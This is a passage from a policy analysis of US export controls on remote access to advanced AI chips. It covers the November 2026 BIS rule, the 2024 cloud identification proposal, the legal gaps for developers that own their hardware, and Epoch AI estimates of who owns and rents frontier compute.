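A chip seller normally knows who is buying, but to comply with section 744.24 it also has to learn who will rent from the buyer. A note to the section says that an exporter that wants to show it lacked "knowledge" should obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to provide it to BIS. "Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the 2024 identification proposal.

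The records must show whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. This goes further than the licence requirement, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A start-up in Singapore with a large Chinese minority shareholder may not be a restricted-country company, but the shareholding should appear in the records. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

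If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the seller must treat this as a red flag. BIS will then presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping the chips. Without this presumption, a seller would benefit from asking few questions.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer plans to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. It asks for the data centre's customer records and finds that a Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai will rent 900 of the chips. Those 900 chips total about 14.2 million TPP, so the manufacturer needs a licence. The condition applies to the data centre as a whole, so the manufacturer would apparently need a licence for the other 1,100 chips as well. The data centre would probably also need one for later deliveries, even of chips for Japanese customers. Many data centres may turn away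 large Chinese customers to avoid these requirements.

The check becomes harder if the Singaporean company is independent but works for a client in Shanghai. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted-country company, and Katten concludes that it extends to customers that train or provide models for such companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may therefore need to know about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity. Existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Neither ownership records nor the billing records and power readings available to a provider would reveal the client in Shanghai.

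The quality of the check also depends on the data centre, which has a commercial interest in the sale. The seller receives the data centre's records but does not have to observe the machines or their users directly. Unlike the 2024 identification proposal, section 744.24 does not require reports of large training runs, and it creates no general register of customers. BIS sees the records when it requests them or when someone applies for a licence.

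### Changes after the chips arrive

If a data centre begins to provide restricted-country companies with computing above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence, even if the data centre bought the chips long ago and they have not moved. The change counts as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

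From 19 November 2026, a seller that sells without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement and about its duty to follow BIS's KYC guidance. The recipient then cannot easily claim ignorance of the restriction. But the seller has few ways to discover a change that happens two years later, unless it wants to make another sale.

Data centres that provided restricted-country companies with computing above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS warns that those without a licence by then may face future export restrictions, which could leave them unable to replace or expand their hardware. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the transition. Shipments already on their way at publication have a separate 30-day grace period.

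The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes these as systems that suggest products, services or content based on information such as past purchases and search history. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The customer must use the computing only for this purpose, and anyone who relies on the exception must file a notice with BIS.

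This exception brings back the problem of identifying workloads. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, and a company such as ByteDance develops both. A data centre that cannot see the customer's code can only rely on the customer's declaration. The classifiers tested by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp would not help much, because recommender systems also need training. BIS would need evidence about the type of model, and providers have no established way to obtain it.

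### The older control and its 50 per cent test

Since 2023, a second control, in section 744.23(a)(3), has required a licence to export advanced chips to a third country if they are "for an entity" whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a restricted country. BIS now interprets this to include chips in a data centre where restricted-country companies use more than 50% of the computing.

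The two controls apply to different kinds of site. If a small data centre with 100 H100s rents 60 of them to a Chinese company, it provides less than a million TPP, far below the 12,000,000 TPP limit in section 744.24, but the older control applies because the Chinese company is its main user. If a site with 100,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to the same company, the company's share is well under 50%, but the rental exceeds the section 744.24 limit. Customers can therefore avoid both controls only by renting a minor share of a site and staying under the TPP limit.

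BIS maintains that the older control has covered such rentals since 2023. The first National Law Review article treats this as a retroactive prohibition, because the 2023 rule did not expressly say that chips could be "for" a company that only rented their computing power. Under BIS's interpretation, a seller could have broken the law by supplying a data centre that mainly served Chinese customers, even though many in the industry then believed this was legal. The new transition period would not necessarily protect the seller from penalties for those sales.

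### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries, whoever the eventual customer is. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to restricted buyers. The four Southeast Asian countries had become top importers of advanced US chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. Chinese customers used some of those chips remotely, and others may have been smuggled into China.

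BIS will consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce may add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The new requirement for these five countries adds to older ones for other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for three existing groups of countries. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

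Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence, as long as the exporter reports each month's transactions. National Law Review gives the contents of these reports, which are due on the first business day of the following month:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
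- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date

BIS will learn from the reports where American companies are installing chips in these countries, including chips for their own use. The reports contain no details of later rentals, which fall under section 744.24. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive its chips without the country licence and still need a licence to rent them to a large Chinese customer.

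### From "not an export" to a licence requirement

For years BIS took the position that renting out computing power was not an export. TIMEWELL's *Remote Access Export Control Gap* traces this position to a written answer from 2009, under which a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. Providers of ordinary cloud services relied on this advice because it would have been impractical to apply for an export licence every time someone abroad used a server.

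The position mattered little for AI until the chip restrictions of October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the controls to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a restricted country. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the change was meant to stop firms from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and applied when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary bought chips, but it was unclear whether it applied when the subsidiary rented them.

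The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was far broader. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with some exceptions. It treated three tiers of countries differently and set quotas for the middle tier. It also included a control on the parameters of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). BIS believed no model met these criteria at the time.

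On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a replacement "in the future" but gave no date (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). Companies were then unsure which older controls still applied. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on the non-enforcement. Holland & Knight (2026) thought the decision would have limited practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce a rule, but that it had added to the confusion.

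In January 2026, the US government began allowing the sale of some advanced chips to China, including NVIDIA's H200, under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). One condition limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to US customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The importing company must also apply "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the importer must therefore vet its own customers and users, while the exporter must confirm that no banned user will gain access, even after the sale.

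The January rule gave BIS a model for controlling remote use through conditions on chip sales. It also made US policy look inconsistent. A Chinese company might now get permission to have H200s delivered to China, where US officials have little ability to inspect them, while the November rule restricts its access to the same chips in Japan. Both routes involve case-by-case decisions, so BIS could in principle grant or refuse licences consistently.

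On 31 May 2026, BIS tried to settle the question of older controls with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exports to restricted-country companies need a licence even if the company is located elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) links the guidance directly to the confusion after May 2025. The guidance concerned companies that receive chips, so the legal position of companies that rent them remained contested until November.

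The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would create a separate legal category for remote access, which BIS could then control, and leave the definition of an export unchanged. According to TIMEWELL, the House has passed versions of the bill twice, and both stalled in the Senate. The bill had not become law when BIS announced its own rule in November.

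### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers over exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that BIS appears to claim more authority under the act in the November rule than it had previously asserted, because the rule covers a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The rule also departs from the earlier advice on computing capacity. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has also described the bill as an expansion of authority, which is in tension with BIS's claim that it already has the power.

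BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". Its best argument is that section 744.24 regulates what happens to a chip. Export law has long allowed the government to require a licence because of what a buyer intends to do with a product, and a data centre operator that buys chips to serve a Chinese customer has such an intention. On this view, BIS treats certain rentals as a reason to control the export of the hardware, without declaring that renting is itself an export.

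This argument is strongest when a seller ships new chips, since an export clearly takes place and the seller can check the data centre's plans beforehand. It is weaker for chips that are already installed, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a change in the chip's end use or end user, even though the data centre still owns and operates the chip. If that is correct, the same reasoning would seem to have applied to rented computers in 2009. The claim that the older control has covered rentals since 2023 is even weaker, because companies had BIS's published advice to the contrary and no explicit rule replacing it.

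BIS may also have been less enthusiastic about the rule than its name on the document suggests. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it could remove much of the doubt about future rentals, but it would not settle whether BIS was right about rentals since 2023.

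Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS could amend the rule in response. They must comply in the meantime, and the 90-day transition for existing rentals ends only 29 days after the comment deadline.

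## Where the rules stop when the developer owns the hardware

The 2024 identification proposal and the November 2026 rule both apply only when one company gives another the use of its machines. Neither text has a clause exempting developers that train their own models on their own chips, but the definitions don't cover them.

### No offer, no customer, no account

The 2024 identification proposal applies to Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) products. The Bureau of Industry and Security takes its definition from Executive Order 13984, which describes an IaaS product as "any product or service offered to a consumer" that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and on which the consumer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A developer's own cluster meets most of this definition, since it provides processing and runs whatever the developer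 installs. But it isn't an IaaS product, because the developer keeps the machines for its own use and doesn't offer them to a consumer.

In the preamble, BIS removes most of the remaining doubt about whether the definition covers developers that own their hardware. It says the definition covers services where the consumer does not manage or control the hardware, "but rather contracts with a third party to provide access to this hardware". An owner-operator manages its own hardware, with no third party providing access.

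The definition is otherwise broad. It includes free trials, virtual machines that share one server, whole servers reserved for one user, and even content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers. But in each case, one party supplies a service to another.

The duties in the proposal depend on the same relationship between a provider and a customer. A US provider is a US person that "offers" an IaaS product, and the identity check applies when a foreign person opens or maintains an account. A company that runs its own cluster has no account with a provider, even though its engineers log in to the cluster. Nobody has to write a customer identification program for it, and no provider has a transaction to report when it begins a training run.

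### Six arrangements

Several arrangements fall between owning hardware outright and renting it. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS designed part of its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule around the fact that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own the servers, control access to the software and use the computing power.

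The table below assumes that the developer is foreign, because the 2024 proposal requires providers to verify only foreign customers, and that any landlord, lender or cloud provider serving the developer is a US person. For the two export controls, it also assumes that the developer is a restricted-country company and that the hardware is outside the United States, except in the last row. If the developer came from an unrestricted country and trained only for itself, the November 2026 rule would not apply in any of the six cases, and the seller would need a chip licence only for certain destinations, such as Malaysia.

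| Arrangement | Provider and customer | 2024 identification proposal | November 2026 rule | Licence on chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips in one's own building | None | Does not apply | Doubtful: the company serves only itself | Applies |
| Own chips in a colocation site | Landlord and tenant, but only for space and power | Probably does not apply; doubtful if the landlord sells network services | Doubtful: the landlord houses chips it does not own | Applies |
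| Whole site leased exclusively for years, chips included | Landlord and developer | Probably applies | Applies above 12,000,000 TPP | Applies on BIS's 50% test |
| Chips held by a financing company and leased to the developer | Doubtful: the financing company owns the chips but does not run them | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably applies |
| Cloud company training its own model | None for this training run | Does not apply; doubtful between companies in one group | Doubtful: the company serves only itself | Applies |
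| Foreign company's own data centre in the United States | None if it trains for itself | Does not apply; doubtful between companies in one group | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A colocation landlord supplies a building, electricity and cooling, none of which is a computing resource. But the definition includes the word "networks", and many landlords also sell internet connections and related services. BIS reads the definition broadly enough to cover proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic. A landlord that sells network services might therefore have to identify a foreign tenant as a customer for them, even though it has no access to the tenant's chips.

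An exclusive lease that includes the chips looks much more like ordinary cloud rental. The definition covers "dedicated" products, where one customer gets a whole physical machine, and it sets no limit on the number of machines or the length of the contract. It also doesn't require a public offer, so a landlord that negotiated a single contract could still be covered. The landlord has a better argument that it isn't covered if the tenant's engineers run the hardware, because BIS says that an IaaS consumer typically does not manage or control most of it.

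The proposal probably would not apply when a financing company buys chips and leases them to a developer that installs and runs them as its own, although the text does not settle the question. In the preamble, BIS describes giving customers access to machines that someone else runs, whereas the financing company hands over the machines themselves. The doubt arises because Executive Order 13984 requires identity checks on any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of IaaS products, which could be read to include a foreign developer that leases chips this way.

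This kind of financing gives a Chinese developer little protection from export controls. Holland & Knight report that BIS treats chips as "for an entity" if the entity buys them directly or indirectly, so chips that a financing company orders on the developer's behalf would still be for the developer. Katten advise lenders to check export control compliance before lending and to consider making violations an event of default. A lender that repossessed chips abroad and leased them to a company from a restricted country might need a licence for that transfer too.

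A cloud company is not its own customer when it trains its own model. It is less clear whether one company in a group counts as a customer of another. If a US cloud company's research subsidiary in London has an account on the parent's machines, it is a foreign person with an account, and the proposal, read literally, would require the parent to verify it. The same question arises when a foreign developer owns a site in Virginia through a US subsidiary and trains there under the parent's name. BIS could reasonably say that a company does not "offer" products to its own group, but the preamble's definitions leave this open.

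### How far the chip licence reaches

The chip export licence is the only measure in the table that clearly applies to owners abroad. It covers all destinations outside the United States, according to Quartz (2026), which cites BIS's May 2026 guidance. A restricted-country company cannot easily avoid the rental rules by buying chips, because most applications for direct sales to such companies still face a presumption of denial, according to Katten.

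But officials make that decision before the chips arrive. The licence requirement takes the place of an identity check because the exporter must find out who the buyer and its ultimate parent are. It does not by itself require anyone to report a large training run that the owner starts two years later. BIS has even been lenient about chips that restricted-country companies already hold. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that under the May guidance, bona fide data centre operators could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the export rules.

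Officials can bind an owner for longer by attaching conditions to a licence. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen remote users. That condition covers other people's access to the chips, so the recipient could comply fully and still train whatever it liked. The Diffusion Rule would have gone further. According to Mondaq, it included an authorisation that required companies building data centres around the world to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and to report to BIS. These duties would have applied even to owners with no outside customers. The November 2026 rule abolished the authorisation programme.

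### Training a model for someone else

An owner abroad could train a model for another company without letting that company use its machines. Suppose a Japanese company owns 5,000 H100s in Osaka, with an aggregate TPP of about 79 million, and a company in Shanghai hires it to train a model. The Japanese company's engineers do all the work and send the finished parameters to the client. The Osaka site is far above the section 744.24 threshold, but it is uncertain whether the Japanese company "provides access" to computing "to or for" a restricted-country company.

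BIS has a good argument that the rule also covers training a model for a Shanghai company. The word "for" would add little if the rule covered only companies that use the chips themselves. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that the requirement extends to a data centre that gives remote access to an unrestricted customer, if that customer trains models for a restricted-country company or provides models to one. The Shanghai company gets the same model whether it uses the chips itself or another company trains the model for it, and BIS wants to prevent such companies from obtaining models trained on US chips.

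The Japanese company can answer that BIS's example involves a data centre, a customer and the customer's client. In Osaka, the data centre and the customer are one company, and nobody has remote access. The rule does not define "remote access", but WilmerHale take it to generally mean using chips housed in another company's data centre. The Shanghai company buys a model and never uses the chips. If buying a model counted as access to the computing behind it, an owner that trained a model for itself and later sold a copy to a Chinese company might also need a licence, which would greatly extend a rule about data centre capacity.

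The narrow reading also has a strange result, because the need for a licence would depend on the Japanese company's corporate structure. If the company put its chips in one subsidiary and its engineers in another, the engineers' subsidiary would be a customer of the data centre, and the arrangement would match BIS's example. Keeping both in one company would avoid the licence, even though the client, chips and model would be the same. BIS was clearer in its 2024 identification proposal, which included an example requiring a US company to report a model it trained for a foreign client.

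The older control, section 744.23(a)(3), might also apply. BIS says the section covers exports "on behalf of" restricted-country companies, and gives the purchaser and the main remote user only as examples. If the Japanese company bought the chips with an advance payment from its Shanghai client, BIS could call the client an indirect purchaser. That argument would be much weaker if the Japanese company already had the chips when it took on the job.

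A cautious owner would apply for a licence. An owner that didn't might never attract attention, because the chip seller has to ask about the data centre's customer checks, and the Osaka site has no computing customers. It could truthfully present an empty list, which would not raise the red flag that refusing to answer does. To notice such an owner, a seller would have to ask whom it trains models for. Katten recommend that data centre owners and lenders obtain statements from customers about model training, and a seller could ask an owner-operator for the same kind of statement.

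### Data centres inside the United States

The November 2026 rule applies to data centres "worldwide", but it seems to exclude those in the United States. National Law Review points to the wording of the licence requirement, which covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Chips that a US data centre buys and installs domestically have not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a "foreign country". A note in the rule also refers to the "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States.

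A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, while a data centre in Tokyo would need a licence to provide it with 758. The company could also buy the chips for its own data centre in Texas without an export licence, because that requirement applies only to destinations outside the United States. Neither control would limit the scale of training there, though other laws might still stop the project, and moving the chips abroad later would be an export.

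A foreign developer that trains a model on its own hardware in the United States might be able to take the model home. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters, which would have required a licence to copy a large unpublished model from Texas to Shanghai. Other export rules can still prohibit sending technology to particular parties for particular uses.

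The omission fits BIS's stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the problem as remote computing "involving data centers in third countries". Sites in the United States are less of a practical concern because a US court can order the operator to hand over records, and officials can search the building or shut it down. But officials first need a reason to look, and the export rule gives them no list of foreign companies that rent or own large clusters in the United States.

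The 2024 identification proposal would cover part of this gap if BIS adopted it. It defines US IaaS products to include any operated on US territory, whoever owns them. Its duties apply only to providers that are US persons, but a foreign owner would normally run a US site through a locally incorporated subsidiary, which should qualify. That subsidiary would have to verify the identity of any foreign company that rented from it. If the owner rented to nobody and trained its own models, the government would learn no more about the site under the proposal than it does under the November 2026 rule.

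### Whether the rules encourage ownership

Critics of a rule that covers only rented computing can argue that it gives developers a reason to buy. A renter has to pay for the checks, through higher prices if not directly, and disclose its training plans. It also risks losing access to the machines. The 2024 identification proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by people in a particular country, if they were linked to malicious cyber activity. An owner faces none of these burdens or risks. If the largest developers responded by buying hardware, the rule would no longer cover the training runs that matter most.

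The argument applies mainly to foreign developers from unrestricted countries. A US developer would gain almost nothing from owning hardware, because the proposal requires providers to collect basic details from US customers but not to verify their identity or report their training. Companies from restricted countries mostly cannot buy the chips legally, so the November 2026 rule removes an advantage of renting more than it gives them a reason to own.

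For such a developer, the cost of the checks is small next to the cost of a cluster. Suppose an H100 costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, rents for $2.50 an hour, and costs an owner $0.50 an hour in electricity, space and staff. These are round figures for illustration. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 of these chips 90 days:

renting: 32,000 × 2,160 hours × $2.50 ≈ $173 million

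buying: 32,000 × $40,000 = $1.28 billion, before running costs

An owner saves $2.00 for every hour of use, so buying pays off after 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months of continuous use. If the identity check and the training report raised the rental price by 5%, buying would pay off only about seven weeks sooner. Even a 5% increase is implausibly high, because it would add $8.6 million to the cost of this one run for checking one customer's identity and filing one report. A developer that needs its chips around the clock for four years already has good reason to own them, and one that needs them for a single run will still rent, so the added cost would change the decision only for developers close to the break-even point.

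Switching to owned hardware is also slow. If a new site took 18 months from the decision to the first training run, a competitor that rented could complete six 90-day runs before the owner had started one. Colocation shortens the wait because the building and power supply already exist, and leasing chips from a financing company spreads the cost over several years. A developer that wanted to leave the rental market soon would be most likely to choose these arrangements, and the 2024 identification proposal probably doesn't apply to them or is unclear.

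The risk of losing access is a better reason to buy hardware than the cost of compliance. Katten advise data centres abroad to reserve the right to audit customers, and to suspend or terminate service if a restricted-country company is found to be involved. A start-up in Singapore with a large Chinese shareholder might comply with every rule and still fear that a cautious provider will cut it off during a training run. If it bought chips for a site in Japan, the seller would check its ownership once, before delivery. After that it would not depend on a compute provider, although it would still need a licence if it began to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

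Even this start-up has cheaper ways to lower its exposure. It could rent from several providers or use a data centre in the United States, where section 744.24 does not apply. Under the 2024 identification proposal, a foreign developer could avoid both the check and the report by renting from a foreign provider that does not resell US capacity. Some companies commenting on an early version of the proposal in 2021 expected its restrictions to send customers to foreign providers. A rule on rented computing may lead some developers to buy their own hardware, but it would probably lead more of them to switch providers.

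### The customers the rules were written for

Defenders can reply that the rules weren't designed for large hardware owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security opens its 2024 identification proposal by describing hackers who rent servers under temporary registrations, use them for theft or espionage, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who they are. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented server may therefore not learn who rented it.

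A company that owns 32,000 AI chips has spent over a billion dollars on them, based on the figures above. It also needs a site and a large power supply, and it cannot abandon all this and reappear under another name the next day. Requiring it to verify its customer's identity would be pointless, because it is its own customer.

The reply is convincing for the identity check but not for the training reports. An official who knows who owns a cluster still does not know how large a training run the owner plans or how the owner protects the parameters. If the government needs this information when a foreign developer rents 32,000 chips, it is no less useful when the developer owns them.

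Large owners may also become harder to notice, because the 8,000 Rubin chips that can replace those 32,000 H100s would need only about 20 megawatts. Many more companies could own a cluster of that size, and officials could not be sure of knowing about all of them.

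## How much frontier training runs on hardware the developer owns

At the end of 2025, the five American AI developers with the most computing power owned about half of the capacity they used and rented the rest, counting chips owned by their parent companies as their own. This estimate combines figures from Epoch AI and covers all uses of the chips, including research and serving users. Nobody has a comparable count of large training runs, because developers rarely publish how much computation a run took or where it took place.

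### Who holds the chips

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of large AI clusters. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the total performance in their dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. They counted a cluster as mixed if both sectors owned it, or if a government had paid more than a quarter of the cost of a private project. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their clusters than public owners do.

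But a company that owns a cluster may rent it out, so the 80% figure is compatible with almost any amount of training on developers' own machines. Estimates of who owns individual chips have the same problem. Epoch AI measures these holdings in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around five million, or 25% of the world's total, and that Chinese companies together hold just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest US data centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

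Epoch AI bases these figures on chip makers' reported revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company filings and analysts' estimates. It counts a chip when the maker delivers it, which can be months before anyone switches it on. It assigns ownership informally, and its *AI Chip Owners* warns that outside investors may own part of a site listed under one company's name.

Of the five companies, only Google and Meta appear to have AI laboratories near the frontier. The two companies own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but they use much of it outside these laboratories. Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning capacity in 2025 served its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. Meta needs a large share of its capacity to choose the posts and advertisements it shows people. Epoch AI's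 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough guess that each laboratory uses about half of its parent's chips.

### What five developers own and rent

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a later dataset that covers the capacity developers use, whoever owns it. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The last column draws on the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

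| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owned the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, except for about 0.09 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI, except for about 0.06 |

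The developers or their parent companies owned about 3.04 million of the 6.13 million total, or 50%. If the errors in the estimates all shifted the share in the same direction, it would be as low as about 36% or as high as about 70%.

The estimates for OpenAI are better than those for developers that own their hardware, except SpaceXAI. OpenAI published its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using NVIDIA's sales mix. Epoch AI checked the result against an estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which gave nearly the same answer. The figure for Anthropic relies partly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI can estimate fairly well how many chips the parent company owns but has to guess how many its AI laboratory gets. It can't check that guess against cloud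 spending, because moving chips from advertising to AI research within a company doesn't generate a bill.

Developers probably rented a larger share of their computing capacity in 2026. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their capacity that year while the world's total tripled. If the other three developers' capacity also tripled, the owned share would fall from 50% to about 43%.

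### The main developers and their sites

Epoch AI also tracks 99 AI data centres, mainly through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The ranking at the top changes often. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Epoch AI updated on 6 November, ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first at about 1,037 megawatts and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis second at 946. Epoch AI's overview of the same data centres ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so neither ranking is certain.

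The five largest sites by computing capacity are Colossus 2, OpenAI Stargate Abilene in Texas, New Carlisle, Meta Prometheus and Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta. Prometheus is the only one for which Epoch AI lists the same company as owner and sole user. Oracle owns Abilene and Amazon owns New Carlisle, and each serves one outside developer. The owners of Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta each share their site with a customer.

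The table covers ten developers. Epoch AI generally doesn't record who owns the building, so that column is mostly empty.

| Developer | Main known sites | Owner of the chips | Owner of the building | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 sites, including Pryor and New Albany | Google, which also rents from SpaceX | Not recorded | High on ownership, low on which sites train models |
| Meta | Prometheus; Hyperion (under construction) | Meta, which also rents from cloud companies | Not recorded; outside investors will own part of Hyperion | High |
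| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | Not recorded; outside investors own part of some sites | High |
| OpenAI | Abilene; Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin | Oracle; Microsoft | Not recorded | High |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle; Colossus 1; Lake Mariner | Amazon; SpaceX; Fluidstack | Not recorded | High for the first two, moderate for Lake Mariner |
| Microsoft | Fairwater sites, shared with OpenAI | Microsoft, which also rents from CoreWeave and Nscale | Not recorded | Moderate; its own share of the sites is unknown |
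| Amazon | None identified for its own models | Probably Amazon | Not recorded | Low |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei | Alibaba | Not recorded | Moderate |
| DeepSeek (China) | None listed | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mistral (France) | None listed | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The gaps in the last two rows are weak evidence of how these companies obtain computing power. Epoch AI mainly includes sites that will reach about 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and acknowledges that it misses many smaller ones. A 20-megawatt site with 8,000 Rubin chips, as in the earlier example, could easily be missing from its data.

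Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026. In 16-bit formats at 40% utilisation, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 22 days, without Alibaba needing a compute provider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which makes it roughly the same size as Zhangbei.

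### From tenant to owner, and back to landlord

xAI has changed position twice in about two years. In 2024 it trained its model Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. By that September it had put 100,000 chips into operation at its own site, Colossus 1, and for a time it was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the hardware it used. In May 2026 its new parent SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month.

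SpaceX then agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, for $920 million a month. Together with Colossus 1, these chips amount to about 560,000 H100 equivalents, or 40% of SpaceX's capacity in the middle of the year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their agreement for Colossus 1 on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could be training its own models there again within a few months.

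Other hardware owners also rent capacity. In 2025 Meta signed contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, although little of that capacity was running by the end of the year. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents some of those chips to its own customers. When it does, the chips' owner knows that Microsoft is renting them but may not know which developer is using them.

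Anthropic is moving partly in the other direction. Its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public described a new strategy called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as essentially setting up its own data centres to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. But other firms will provide the land, buildings and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest.

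This gives Anthropic more control over its hardware without making it the owner. The first Direct site opened in 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Cape Fear Advisors describe a separate financing vehicle that bought Google-designed chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. This arrangement resembles the financing-company leases whose treatment is unclear under both the 2024 identification proposal and the November 2026 rule.

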